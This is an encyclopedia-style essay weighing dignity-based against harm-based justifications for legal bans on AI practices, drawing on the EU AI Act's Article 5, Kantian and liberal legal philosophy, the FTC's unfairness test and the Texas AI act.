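# Dignity and harm as justifications for banning AI practices

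## What a ban prohibits and what justifies it

A ban on an AI practice legally forbids people to sell or use artificial intelligence in a particular way. Most AI law allows a use under certain conditions, so lawmakers need a stronger reason to forbid a practice outright than to regulate it. On a dignity-based justification, a practice deserves a ban because it fails to treat people as persons, whether or not anyone ends up worse off. On a harm-based justification, lawmakers should ban a practice only because it damages people's interests or is likely to. A further argument rests on autonomy, a person's ability to decide by their own judgement. Some treat autonomy as part of dignity, and others treat it as one of the interests that a practice can damage.

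The European Union's AI Act is the first law anywhere to draw "red lines" for AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The lawmakers who wrote it appealed to both dignity and harm, often in the same sentence.

### Bans and duties to reduce risk

Safety law mostly imposes duties to reduce risk. A manufacturer may sell a car if the brakes pass a test, even though some accidents will still happen. Under a ban, testing cannot make the practice lawful, because the legislature has already judged the risk too great.

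The AI Act bans some practices and allows others on conditions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes four tiers in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). Practices with unacceptable risk are unlawful. High-risk systems are lawful if the companies behind them meet a set of requirements. Systems with a limited transparency risk carry duties of disclosure, and the Act leaves the rest unregulated. A system that scores people for credit is normally high-risk. Its provider, the company that puts it on the market, must manage its risks, control the quality of its data and make human oversight possible. Its deployer, the organisation that uses it, must follow the instructions and in some cases assess the effect on fundamental rights.

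The same system can fall into either tier depending on its use. A credit-scoring system, for example, moves from the high-risk tier to the prohibited one if its use meets the conditions for social scoring. Social scoring means rating people by their behaviour or traits over time and treating them worse because of the rating. The Future of Privacy Forum therefore stresses that the Act bans practices rather than the underlying technologies. Several bans also have exceptions, and *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) sorts the list into absolute and relative prohibitions.

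One recent ban includes a duty to reduce risk. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an EU regulation amending the AI Act, bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems that providers intend for this purpose. It also covers general systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material, but only if the provider has failed to install reasonable and adequate safeguards. For providers of these general systems, the ban works much like a safety standard.

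### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the Act originally banned eight practices: harmful manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, predicting crime from personality profiles alone, scraping faces to build recognition databases, inferring emotions at work or in education, using biometric data to sort people by sensitive traits, and live facial recognition by police in public places. The 2026 amendment raised the total to ten.

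The first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025. The two additions began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the Commission announced in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent reference page on the amendment, records that the duties on high-risk systems were delayed by 16 months for the uses that the Act lists and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. Companies therefore face the bans well before most of the duties to reduce risk.

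A breach of Article 5 carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more. The European Commission concludes that authorities should read the bans narrowly because the penalty is so heavy and a breach intrudes so far on other people's freedom. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what Article 5 means. The Act does not cover some activities, including military uses and research on systems that have not yet reached the market.

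EU lawmakers explain their reasons in recitals, the numbered paragraphs that precede the binding articles. In Recital 28, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, they call manipulative, exploitative and social control practices "particularly harmful and abusive" and justify banning them because they contradict the Union's values and fundamental rights. They list respect for human dignity first, followed by freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law, and then fundamental rights, including privacy, data protection and the rights of the child.

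Recital 28 describes the practices as harmful, but the stated reason for banning them is that they conflict with values and rights. This makes the justification closer to a dignity-based one than a harm-based one. It is not purely dignity-based, though, because someone who cared only about harm could support most of the same bans based on the word "harmful".

### What dignity means

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, writers mainly used "dignity" to mean rank or elevated position until about 1830–1850. Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 gives it that sense. Rank is unequal by nature, so a bishop has more dignity in this sense than a ploughman, and he can lose it if he is disgraced.

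In modern law, human dignity is a worth or status that all people share equally and that nobody has to earn. By 1948 this meaning was established enough for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to open with it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Dignity* lists four features that people commonly associate with dignity in international law: every human being has it, no one can lose it, it does not depend on conduct, and it takes priority when it conflicts with other considerations. The last feature is important in arguments for bans because a consideration that always takes priority leaves little room for weighing a practice's advantages against its disadvantages.

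In 1785, Immanuel Kant gave the best-known account of what respect for this worth requires, which is that people always treat one another as ends and "never merely as a means". The word "merely" matters because people can use one another as means without doing wrong. A customer uses a baker to get bread, for example, but the baker has agreed to the sale and could have refused. It is wrong to treat someone as though their own purposes and judgement did not count at all. Kant's principle is easier to turn into a prohibition than the idea of equal worth alone, because it identifies a way of treating people that is always wrong.

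Historians of philosophy doubt that the modern idea of dignity comes from Kant alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Darwall traces the link between dignity and rights to Samuel Pufendorf, a natural lawyer who wrote a century before Kant. Pufendorf observed that anyone who makes a demand of another person already treats them as answerable, with a standing of their own. On Darwall's reading, dignity is an authority to make claims on other people. This helps explain how someone who has lost nothing can still have a complaint when others ignore a claim that person was entitled to make.

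Lawyers use dignity in two ways, which Deryck Beyleveld and Roger Brownsword called empowerment and constraint. Dignity as empowerment gives people rights they may use as they choose. Dignity as constraint rules out certain ways of using human beings, and courts have sometimes enforced it against people who had freely agreed to the treatment. A ban on an AI practice could serve either purpose, and mentioning dignity in a law's recitals does not make clear which.

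### What harm means

Harm is a setback to a person's interests, the things in which they have a stake, such as health, money, safety or reputation. An act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. EU lawmakers come close to this idea in recital 29 of the AI Act, as published by Mishcon de Reya. They describe significant harms as those with "sufficiently important adverse impacts on physical, psychological health or financial interests", and they include harms that build up over time.

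Measurable harm is narrower than harm in general, covering only damage that evidence can establish and that can be compared in size with other damage. A drained bank account is a clear example. A gradual loss of trust in other people may also be a real harm but is hard to measure, so a harm-based justification does not in itself require lawmakers to quantify every harm. They also do not have to wait until someone has been harmed, because a sufficient likelihood of damage is enough.

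A harmless wrong is an act that wrongs someone without leaving them worse off. Suppose a lodger reads the landlord's diary, tells nobody and puts it back, and the landlord never finds out. Most people would agree that the lodger has wronged the landlord, but it is much harder to name an interest of the landlord's that was harmed, unless one counts an interest in not having one's diary read.

If people have an interest in respectful treatment as such, every violation of dignity is a harm by definition, and the two justifications are no longer distinct. They differ only if an interest is something a person could lose apart from the wrong itself. How broadly to define an interest is one of the main points on which defenders of the two justifications disagree, and some apparent disagreements about bans are really about this definition.

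### Why a rule exists and what breaks it

Arguments about AI bans often confuse a rule's ground with its elements. The ground is the reason lawmakers give for having the rule. An element is a condition that someone must prove to show that the rule was broken.

The common law has long required proof of damage for some claims but not others. A walker who crosses a field without permission commits trespass even if the grass springs back and the owner loses nothing, because the owner has to prove only the entry. Negligence requires damage, so if a driver carelessly runs a red light and misses everyone, no bystander can sue for negligence, though the driver may have committed a traffic offence.

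In these two cases the ground and the elements match. Trespass protects an owner's right to decide who comes in, so entering without permission is enough to break the rule. Negligence exists to compensate people for their losses, so the claimant must show a loss. In other rules the ground and the elements differ. Speed limits exist because fast driving kills people, but harm is not one of the elements, so a driver can break the limit on an empty road. Lawmakers often write rules this way when damage is likely across many cases but difficult to prove in any one of them.

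The EU ban on manipulation has the opposite mismatch, because it is justified by dignity but requires harm. In explaining its purpose, the European Commission appeals to the right to human dignity, which it says includes individual autonomy, and condemns systems that "reduce individuals to mere tools for achieving certain ends". This closely follows the wording of Kant's principle. The Commission then sets out four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply, and the last is that the distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

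A shopping assistant might use hidden cues to steer a customer from one brand of tea to another at the same price. The objection from dignity applies in full because the system bypasses the customer's judgement to benefit the seller, but the ban does not cover this case because the customer suffers no significant harm to health or finances. The Commission places manipulative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm outside the ban's scope. The lawmakers may have added the harm requirement to reserve a very heavy penalty for serious cases, which would fit the Commission's view that authorities should read the bans narrowly.

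The 2026 ban on intimate images has a similar mixture of reasons but different elements. The European Parliament and Council cite victims' dignity, autonomy and private life, and in the same sentence "potentially serious lasting psychological and other harms". The conditions they then describe concern the realism of the image, the consent of the person depicted, and the provider's purpose and safeguards. None of these conditions requires psychological damage to a particular victim.

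One therefore cannot infer the elements of a ban from its justification, or the justification from the elements. A company that shows its product harmed no one may have a complete defence under the manipulation ban without addressing the reason for the ban. A regulator cannot make up for missing evidence of harm by citing dignity in a recital. The justification does keep some legal force after the law has passed. The Commission notes that the Act must be interpreted in the light of fundamental rights, so dignity can influence how a court reads a vague word such as "significant". The justification also matters when lawmakers decide which practices to add to the list of bans or remove from it.

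### Where the two justifications part

For many practices, it makes no difference whether a ban is justified by dignity or by harm. An app that tricks lonely pensioners out of their savings, for example, is objectionable on both grounds. But the two justifications lead to different answers on five questions.

The two justifications differ first in scope. A dignity-based justification can cover wrongs that cause no harm, such as a hidden cue that changes only which brand of tea someone buys. A harm-based justification cannot cover those wrongs, but it can cover damage that involves no disrespect, such as the damage caused when a well-meant medical system makes dangerous mistakes.

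A second difference between the two justifications is the effect of consent. If the objection to a practice is that it harms a person, that person's informed consent to the risk usually weakens the case for a ban. If the objection is that the practice degrades people, consent may not weaken the case, depending on whether dignity is understood as empowerment or as constraint.

Harms vary in size, so lawmakers can weigh them against benefits. They did so for live facial recognition by police, allowing exceptions in recital 33 (in Mishcon de Reya's text) where a substantial public interest "outweighs the risks". Someone who believes that dignity always takes priority cannot accept such a trade-off, at least where the practice does violate dignity.

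The justification also affects how durable a ban is. If engineers remove the risk that justified a ban, the ban loses its support, but a ban based on how a practice treats people can stay justified despite any technical improvement. Article 5 can be revised under either justification, because the Act requires the Commission to keep the list of banned practices under review. The only revision so far has made the list longer.

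Finally, the two justifications require different kinds of support. People who want to ban a practice because of harm need evidence that it causes damage or probably will, and studies can prove them wrong. Those who appeal to dignity need an argument that the practice treats people as less than persons, and it is much less clear what evidence could count against that argument.

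## The case for banning practices that violate dignity

Supporters of dignity-based bans have to explain what it means to treat people as less than persons. Many begin with Kant's rule against treating anyone merely as a means. *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* points out that this rule is only half of Kant's formula of humanity, which also commands us always to treat humanity as an end. The formula covers humanity in oneself as well as in other people.

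### Using people and merely using them

In *Harm Principles*, the legal philosopher James Edwards uses G. A. Cohen's account of the difference between ordinary use of a person, such as buying bread from a baker, and merely using someone. A traveller may deal with a ticket-seller only to get a ticket, much as he would use a machine, as long as he also respects the seller as "an independent centre of value" with projects of his own. A traveller who punches the seller and grabs the ticket shows no such respect. Edwards notes that a little restraint is not enough, since the attacker could not excuse the punch by pointing out that he had refrained from murder.

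In Kant's own example, a borrower promises to repay a loan while planning not to. The lender cannot agree to this plan, because it works only if he does not know about it. Suppose the borrower then wins a lottery and repays the loan on time after all. The lender has lost nothing, but the borrower still used him when making the promise. Kant's principle can therefore condemn an act that leaves nobody worse off.

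### Dignity as a rank that everyone holds

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from the older meaning of dignity as rank. In the 2012 book *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, Waldron argues that modern societies kept the idea of high rank and extended it to everyone. A nobleman could once insist that nobody strike him and that only his peers try him. Ordinary people now have comparable rights not to be assaulted and to have a fair trial. On this account, dignity is a legal status that carries rights and duties, as citizenship does.

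Waldron argues that ordinary court procedure recognizes this status. A court hears the accused person's side, lets a lawyer argue it and gives reasons for the verdict. Waldron contrasts this with deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, neither of which has a point of view to present. An institution can therefore violate someone's dignity by the way it reaches a decision, even if the decision is correct. For example, a court that convicts a guilty person without a hearing reaches the right verdict but treats the defendant as if they had no point of view to present.

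Waldron's account gives lawmakers a more concrete test than Kant's formula, since they can check whether people had a hearing and received reasons. But it concerns how the law treats people, and a shop does not owe its customers a trial. Anyone who extends the account to companies has to argue that some of them, such as banks that decide who can borrow, have enough power over people's lives to owe those people similar protections.

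### The argument from harmless wrongs

In 1859, John Stuart Mill wrote that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. Many liberals accept some version of this harm principle, but the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein argues in his 2006 article *Beyond the Harm Principle* that they should abandon it.

Ripstein's main example, which Spena (2010), in *Harmless Rapes*, quotes, is a stranger who lets himself into someone's home while the owner is out and takes a nap in the owner's bed. His tools do not damage the locks. He brings his own sheets, wears a hairnet and lint-free pyjamas, and is too light to wear out the mattress. In Edwards's retelling, nobody ever learns of the visit. The argument then runs as follows:

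1. The stranger wrongs the owner.
2. The stranger harms nobody, on any plausible account of harm.
3. A liberal state may nevertheless make what he did a crime.
4. Harm is therefore not necessary for a justified ban.

The rule that trespass requires no damage supports the first premise. In 1835, an American court applied it to a defendant who took a surveyor onto someone else's land without marking a tree or cutting a bush (*Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms* reprints the case). A federal appeals court applied it to Google in 2010, when a couple sued the company for entering their land. According to Harvard Law School, the owners could expect at least nominal damages, perhaps $1. Both were civil claims, however, and a landowner's right to damages does not show that the state may prosecute, so the cases do little to support the third premise.

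The second premise depends on what counts as harm. Edwards notes that for Joel Feinberg, who developed Mill's principle in the 1980s, a trespass can set back an owner's interests even if the owner never notices it. Antony Duff, another legal philosopher, objects to rescuing the harm principle this way. He argues that if its defenders widen the definition of harm whenever they want to forbid an act, the principle no longer rules anything out.

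John Gardner and Stephen Shute give another reason to separate wrongs from harms. They discuss the rape of an unconscious victim who never finds out, and argue that distress cannot be what makes rape wrong. As Spena explains their reasoning, victims feel violated because someone has violated them, and the feeling would have no basis if the wrong consisted only of the feeling. *Sex, Reasons, Pro Tanto Wronging, and the Structure of Rape Liability* disputes that the case is harmless, on the grounds that this claim relies on an outdated view of trauma that overlooks how the nervous system responds to a threat without deliberation. This objection does not affect Ripstein's case, in which the stranger never touches anyone.

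Edwards gives a stronger reply, which is that a ban covers a type of act, so its justification need not depend on what one stranger did. Edwards compares a world that forbids all trespass with one that forbids only harmful trespass. In the second world, more people would enter houses they believed to be empty, and some would be mistaken. Worried owners would spend more on locks, and those who could not afford them would enjoy their homes less. Forbidding even harmless trespass would probably prevent these harms, so a harm-based justification can support the ban.

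Ripstein considers this the wrong explanation. A little pollution matters because it adds to everyone else's, but the nap is equally objectionable whether one person or thousands do it. The owner's complaint is about what the stranger did, not about burglaries others might commit. Edwards can accept this, because the harm principle in this form is not meant to explain why trespass is wrong. It requires only that a ban prevent some harm, and lawmakers may also forbid trespass because it is wrong.

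The argument therefore shows that a ban can be justified even if the forbidden act is not itself harmful, but it leaves open whether every ban must prevent some harm. To show that a ban need not, Ripstein would need a case in which banning a whole type of wrong was justified even though it prevented no harm. Edwards imagines people who trespass at night with no chance of being discovered. Stopping them would prevent no harm, and Edwards doubts that the state could justify the damage that punishment would do to them and their families.

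Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that dignity is the right basis for a ban. Ripstein would replace the harm principle with a "sovereignty principle", under which the state may restrict conduct only to "secure the mutual independence of free persons from each other". This principle has much in common with Kant's idea that people have purposes of their own, but it is based on independence, so supporters of dignity-based bans have to show that the practices they oppose violate a person's independence or some other part of their status.

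### Being scored and being steered

Suppose a letting agency's software rates how reliable each applicant is, using data about people with similar jobs and addresses. One applicant gets a low rating, but the landlord has already chosen her, so the rating changes nothing and she never learns of it. If the agency wronged her, it did so without harming her.

Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, explain how scoring people might wrong them. Scoring systems sort people into ready-made categories based on groups and past events, and a fully automated system usually considers nothing else about the person. Orwat and colleagues argue that relying only on such numbers means choosing efficiency over recognition of the individual. They cite a Finnish tribunal that criticised a lender for judging an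 applicant's creditworthiness from statistics about other people. That was a discrimination case, but the criticism also fits Waldron's account, because an applicant cannot answer for what other borrowers did.

Scoring differs from trespass because a homeowner has a clear right to keep strangers out, while nobody has a general right to stop others from forming opinions about them. Landlords judged applicants by their jobs long before they had software. Orwat and colleagues acknowledge that all computerised processing of personal data treats people as numbers, even when a human makes the decision. The first premise therefore needs a separate defence for scoring, perhaps that anyone with power over an important part of a person's life owes that person a hearing.

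That defence supports a right to see and challenge a score more directly than it supports a ban. It would justify a ban if no hearing could fix the problem. Orwat and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider prohibiting automated decisions when the organisation cannot explain the criteria and how the system weighs them, or when the decision concerns something essential to a decent life. A hearing would be pointless in the first case because the applicant would not know what to respond to.

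Ripstein's argument applies more easily to steering. The shopping assistant that secretly steers a customer to another tea leaves the customer no worse off, but the seller's method resembles the false promise because the customer cannot agree to or refuse an influence that works only while it stays hidden. Requiring sellers to disclose such a method would amount to banning it. Mill wrote that individuals are sovereign over their own body and mind, and secretly influencing someone's mind looks a little like entering their house without permission.

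But influencing someone's mind differs from entering their house, because people influence one another all the time without asking. A shop assistant who smiles at a customer, for example, has not trespassed. Supporters of a ban therefore need to say which influences go too far, as theories of manipulation try to do. They also have to answer Edwards's reply that a harm-based ban could cover harmless steering if allowing it would make harmful steering more common.

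### Research on dignity and AI

Sue Anne Teo's 2023 article *Human Dignity and AI* maps the concept of dignity and examines how useful it is for addressing the problems AI creates. Aizenberg and van den Hoven's *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) approaches dignity through three ways of violating it, taken from the philosopher Moshe Halbertal: humiliating people, using them as interchangeable means to an end, and rejecting what they have to contribute.

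Aizenberg and van den Hoven find examples of all three in AI. Biased decisions that people cannot understand leave them helpless, which is a form of humiliation. Companies that collect personal data on a large scale for online advertising use people as interchangeable sources of profit. Automation can make whole communities of workers feel superfluous.

The last example shows how broad the list is. Few people would ban a machine because it does someone's job, even if losing the job is humiliating, so a violation of dignity in this sense cannot be enough for a ban. Aizenberg and van den Hoven aim instead to help engineers design better systems. They ask the people a system affects what a value requires in that setting, then turn the answers into technical requirements. Privacy, for example, might require informed consent, which engineers could implement by collecting data only from people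 who opt in. The answers can vary by setting, which suits design but makes a general prohibition hard to write.

Orwat and colleagues looked for criteria that regulators could use to assess risks to dignity, and concluded in November 2022 that nobody had yet worked them out. Among other things, regulators would need to know when a system instrumentalises people, what counts as humiliation or contempt, and when a person's consent matters. They would also have to interpret the object formula, the German test of whether someone has become a mere object. Some business and government practices already combine profiles from several sources, so society would have to decide when a profile is comprehensive enough to violate dignity.

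The AI Act was still a proposal at the time. Its final bans partly avoid the problem because none of them requires a violation of dignity, but lawmakers still face it if they want to add a ban on grounds of dignity.

Broad exceptions can weaken a rule meant to protect dignity. According to Orwat and colleagues, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions to protect people from being treated as mere objects. They argue that its exceptions are so wide that it mostly sets the conditions under which such decisions are lawful.

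### The objection that "mere means" is too vague

Critics argue that the idea of using someone merely as a means is too unclear to justify a ban. Samuel Kerstein shows in *Treating Others Merely as Means* (2009) that some interpretations condemn ordinary conduct. Under one interpretation, a tennis player who tries to win a tournament by beating an opponent treats the opponent merely as a means, because the opponent also wants to win and so cannot share the player's aim.

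Other interpretations allow too much. *Treating Others as Means, but not Merely as Means* warns that people can defend impermissible acts by claiming to respect humanity at the same time. It examines the debate about "saviour siblings", children conceived partly so that their tissue can treat a sick brother or sister. The parents use the child as a means, but they may also love the child for its own sake, and the article finds that participants in the debate apply Kant's formula vaguely at best. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin went further and called dignity a useless concept in medical ethics.

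Supporters of dignity-based bans can reply that a principle may have clear cases even if its boundaries are disputed. The false promise is wrong on almost any interpretation. The tennis match is acceptable if the test is whether the other person could agree to the treatment, because the opponent entered the tournament knowing that others would try to win. Kerstein responds to the implausible results by reconstructing the principle. The principle can also justify a ban without being part of the ban's legal test, so regulators need not apply it themselves.

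Harm is also an imprecise idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* describes competing accounts of harm as a setback to a person's interests or to their autonomy. It is hard to explain on the autonomy account why hurting an animal harms it. Derek Parfit even included being "deprived of dignity" in a list of things that might be bad for a person in themselves.

This reply works for practices close to the clear cases, such as deception. It is less convincing for scoring, where people disagree about whether anyone is wronged. Knowing that a false promise treats people merely as means does little to help a lawmaker decide whether a credit score treats borrowers that way.

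### The objection that dignity lets the state enforce morals

If a ban does not have to prevent harm, a majority might forbid whatever it finds degrading. Legal moralism is the view that immorality is itself a reason to forbid something. Its best-known defender is Patrick Devlin, a British judge who argued that immorality gives society a prima facie right to legislate. Devlin judged how far society should tolerate immoral conduct partly by how widely and strongly people disapproved of it. A state that enforced all of Kant's formula would also have a reason to police people's private lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, Kant thought that people could treat themselves merely as means by lying or by giving in to lust.

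Ripstein's sovereignty principle avoids this problem because it allows the state to act only when one person interferes with another's independence. Supporters of dignity-based bans can accept the same limit and forbid only practices that wrong a particular person. A ban on hidden steering would fall within this limit, since the customer has a complaint against the seller. The limit would probably rule out a ban on a chatbot that insults adults who pay to be insulted. Anyone who wants to ban that chatbot because it degrades humanity must either defend legal moralism or explain why the users' consent does not count.

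Some philosophers defend legal moralism. They point out that immorality is only one reason for a ban and that other considerations can outweigh it. Devlin considered homosexuality immoral but concluded that individual liberty outweighed the case for punishing private sex between consenting men. Duff would limit the criminal law to public wrongs. These limits make legal moralism less threatening, but they depend on lawmakers striking the right balance. People whom the majority already despises have good reason to doubt that lawmakers will do so.

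Allowing bans only on harmful practices does not fully protect unpopular minorities either. Hamish Stewart imagines a society in which the thought of other people drinking carrot juice traumatises many people so badly that they can no longer pursue their own projects. Edwards acknowledges that a ban might then prevent harm. Under Ripstein's principle, the ban would still be unjustified, because drinking carrot juice does not interfere with anyone else's independence.

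## The case for banning only what causes harm

People who would ban only harmful practices can still think disrespect matters. They can agree that a shop wrongs its customers when it secretly steers them, but deny that the state should punish the shop if nobody loses anything. Their view is about when the state may use force. Customers remain free to criticise the shop or buy elsewhere.

### Mill's principle

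In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that people may interfere with someone's freedom only to prevent harm to others. He applied this principle to legal penalties and to "the moral coercion of public opinion", so neighbours who try to drive out an unbeliever need the same justification as a court that fines him. A person's own good does not justify force, so friends may plead with a man who is drinking himself to death but may not lock up his wine. Mill made an exception for children, who still need protection from their own choices.

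Mill's defence of free speech helps explain this distrust of moral conviction as a reason for bans. He argued that anyone who silences an opinion because they are sure it is false assumes they cannot be wrong. He thought this mistake was most dangerous when people condemned an opinion as immoral or impious. The Athenian court that put Socrates to death for impiety and immorality probably believed the charges. A legislature that bans a practice as degrading could make the same kind of error, and its members would have little except their own conviction to check their judgment against.

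### Feinberg's definition of harm

Mill never said exactly what counts as harm. Feinberg supplied a definition in the four volumes of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (1984–1988). For the harm principle, one person harms another only by both setting back the other's interests and wronging them. A baker who opens a better shop across the road may ruin an older bakery, but the newcomer has violated nobody's rights, so the loss is not a harm in this sense. A boxer whose nose is broken in a fair match was not wronged either, because he freely accepted the risk.

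Feinberg measured a setback against what would otherwise have happened. *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003) discusses both this test and one that compares a person's condition before and after. The two can give different results. Suppose a budgeting chatbot steers a user into a poor savings account that earns her €100 in interest, when honest advice would have earned her €400. She is richer than before, but €300 worse off than she would have been.

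Harm in this sense is a reason for a ban, but not a sufficient one. In Feinberg's formulation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, preventing harm to others is "always a good reason" for a criminal law if the law would work and there is probably no equally effective alternative with fewer drawbacks. The case for a ban therefore fails if a labelling rule would prevent the same losses with fewer drawbacks. The encyclopedia criticizes Feinberg for leaving these practical limits out of his definition of legal moralism, which makes legal moralists look less careful than they are.

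Once both sides accept the same limits, they disagree only about whether a wrong that sets back no one's interests is a reason for a ban. Michael Moore, a legal moralist, argues that people care about harm to victims because causing it breaches a moral obligation. Feinberg can accept much of this, since his definition of harm already requires a wrong, but he denies that a wrong alone is a reason for a ban.

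Feinberg also accepted serious offence to other people as a ground for criminal law. Offence covers disgust, shame and similar states that usually pass without damaging anyone's interests. His main illustration is a crowded bus on which passengers do revolting things in front of a rider who cannot easily get off. He argued that lawmakers should weigh how intense and lasting the offence is, and how easily people can avoid it, against the value of the conduct and whether it could be done elsewhere. A screen in a railway station that generates obscene insults about passing commuters might fail this test. An adult who pays a chatbot for insults at home is a willing audience, so the neighbours' disgust at knowing about it would not justify a ban.

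The last volume of Feinberg's series is about harmless wrongdoing. Feinberg thought that most acts that wrong someone also set back that person's interests to some degree, even a trespass nobody notices. The remaining cases are mostly evils that give nobody a personal grievance, such as a private act that others consider depraved. He accepted that some of these may really be bad, but argued that they are hardly ever bad enough to justify taking away people's liberty.

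### Why require harm

Requiring proof of harm before banning a practice protects people from a hostile majority. Smith (1998), in *Law, limits of*, describes the usual liberal strategy of insisting that opponents of an unpopular activity clearly show it to be harmful before they outlaw it. For example, a company might sell a chatbot that imitates customers' dead relatives. Many people would find this distasteful, but the product would stay legal unless officials could say who is worse off and in what way.

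Researchers can also test claims about harm. A regulator could give half of a group of volunteers a shopping assistant that uses hidden cues and the other half the same assistant without the cues, then compare what the two halves spend. The second half's spending would show roughly what the first half would have spent without the cues, which is the comparison Feinberg's definition needs. If a large trial found no difference, supporters of a ban would have to give up the claim about spending or look for another harm. But trials measure average effects rather than the effect on a particular person, and researchers cannot ethically expose people to a product they expect to injure them.

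A harm requirement also lets lawmakers weigh a practice's benefits, which can favor a milder remedy than a ban. A chatbot that assesses medical symptoms might miss some serious illnesses but send many more people to a doctor in time. A harm theorist can count both groups and may conclude that better warnings would do more good than a ban. But this method could let many small benefits outweigh a terrible loss to a few people. Liberals also disagree about what counts as harm and whose harm matters. Smith notes that some of them, dissatisfied with these disputes, stopped balancing individual against social harm and turned to theories of individual rights.

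### The FTC's unfairness test

American consumer law already has a harm requirement. The Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair" business practices. By 1964 it judged unfairness by considering whether a practice injured consumers, whether it violated public policy and whether it was unethical or unscrupulous. The last consideration could have supported bans based on dignity. But in a 1980 policy statement, the commissioners wrote that they had never relied on it alone and would not do so in future, because truly unethical conduct almost always also injures consumers or violates public policy.

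The commissioners had a political reason to focus on injury. According to a 2003 account from the FTC, the agency had misused its power in the 1970s to legislate against perceived violations of "public policy", which caused consternation in Congress. Congress wrote the injury test into the statute in 1994. *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024) quotes the provision, under which the agency has "no authority" to call a practice unfair unless it meets three conditions:

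1. The practice causes substantial injury to consumers or is likely to.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Public policy can still serve as evidence but not as the primary basis for a decision, as Fair (2019) explains.

In the 1980 statement, substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety. Trivial and speculative harms do not count, and emotional harm ordinarily does not. The FTC would not ban an advertisement merely because it offended some viewers' tastes or social beliefs. This test for a ban is stricter than Feinberg's, which allowed some bans on serious offence. When weighing benefits, the commissioners also counted the burdens a remedy would place on society, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate.

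The condition about avoidable injury reflects a concern for people's choices. The FTC expects consumers to compare products and reject bad ones, so it mostly acts when a seller gets in the way. In one case, a company's workers took apart furnaces in people's homes and refused to reassemble them until the owners bought parts or services. Someone who cares about autonomy would object to this too, but the FTC's test also requires substantial injury. The unfairness rule therefore doesn't protect a customer whom a hidden cue steers to another tea at the same price. The separate rule against deception might help if the seller made a misleading claim. Fair notes that the FTC does not have to prove actual injury under that rule, as long as the claim was material to the decision to buy or use the product.

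The FTC applied the unfairness test twice to an AI writing tool called Rytr and reached opposite results. In December 2024 it banned the company from offering any service for generating customer reviews, reasoning that users could produce fake ones in bulk. A new majority lifted the ban in December 2025, concluding in the *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the original complaint had not adequately alleged that the tool caused or was likely to cause substantial injury. The complaint alleged that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but not that anyone had published a false one. The earlier majority had also asserted, without evidence, that the tool had almost no legitimate use.

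The reversal illustrates how a harm test can restrain a regulator, because the possibility of misuse was not enough to justify the order. It also suggests that the test leaves room for politics. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports that the agency cited President Trump's AI Action Plan, which told it to reexamine orders that burden AI innovation. The law had not changed between the two decisions, and neither majority had measured how much damage the reviews did.

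### The Texas act

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to commit physical self-harm, harm someone else or engage in crime.

This rule is justified largely by harm, but breaking it requires intent. A developer who builds a chatbot to talk users into suicide breaks the law even if every user ignores it, while a developer whose careless design contributes to several deaths does not break this rule. Judged by damage alone, the second case is far worse. Requiring intent does protect people who make general-purpose tools from liability for every misuse, and the act separately shields a defendant when somebody else uses the system in a prohibited way.

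Other parts of the act depart further from a harm test. In the Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill, the stated aims include individual rights and privacy as well as public safety. The following rules need no proof of injury to health or finances:

- Government bodies may not score people socially if this leads, or may lead, to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to a violation of their legal rights.
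- Government bodies may not use AI to identify individuals from biometric data without consent if gathering the data would infringe their rights.
- Nobody may build or deploy a system with the sole intent of impairing constitutional rights.
- Nobody may intentionally build or distribute a chatbot that describes sexual conduct while imitating a child, even if no real child is involved.

A harm theorist might defend the last rule by arguing that such chatbots encourage abuse, but the state does not have to prove that they do. The act's rule on discrimination departs from a harm test in the other direction, because it may leave a large, measurable harm unpunished. Evidence that a system has a worse effect on one racial group is not enough by itself to prove unlawful intent.

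Only the attorney general can bring a case under these rules, and only after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The penalty is $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that a court considers impossible to fix.

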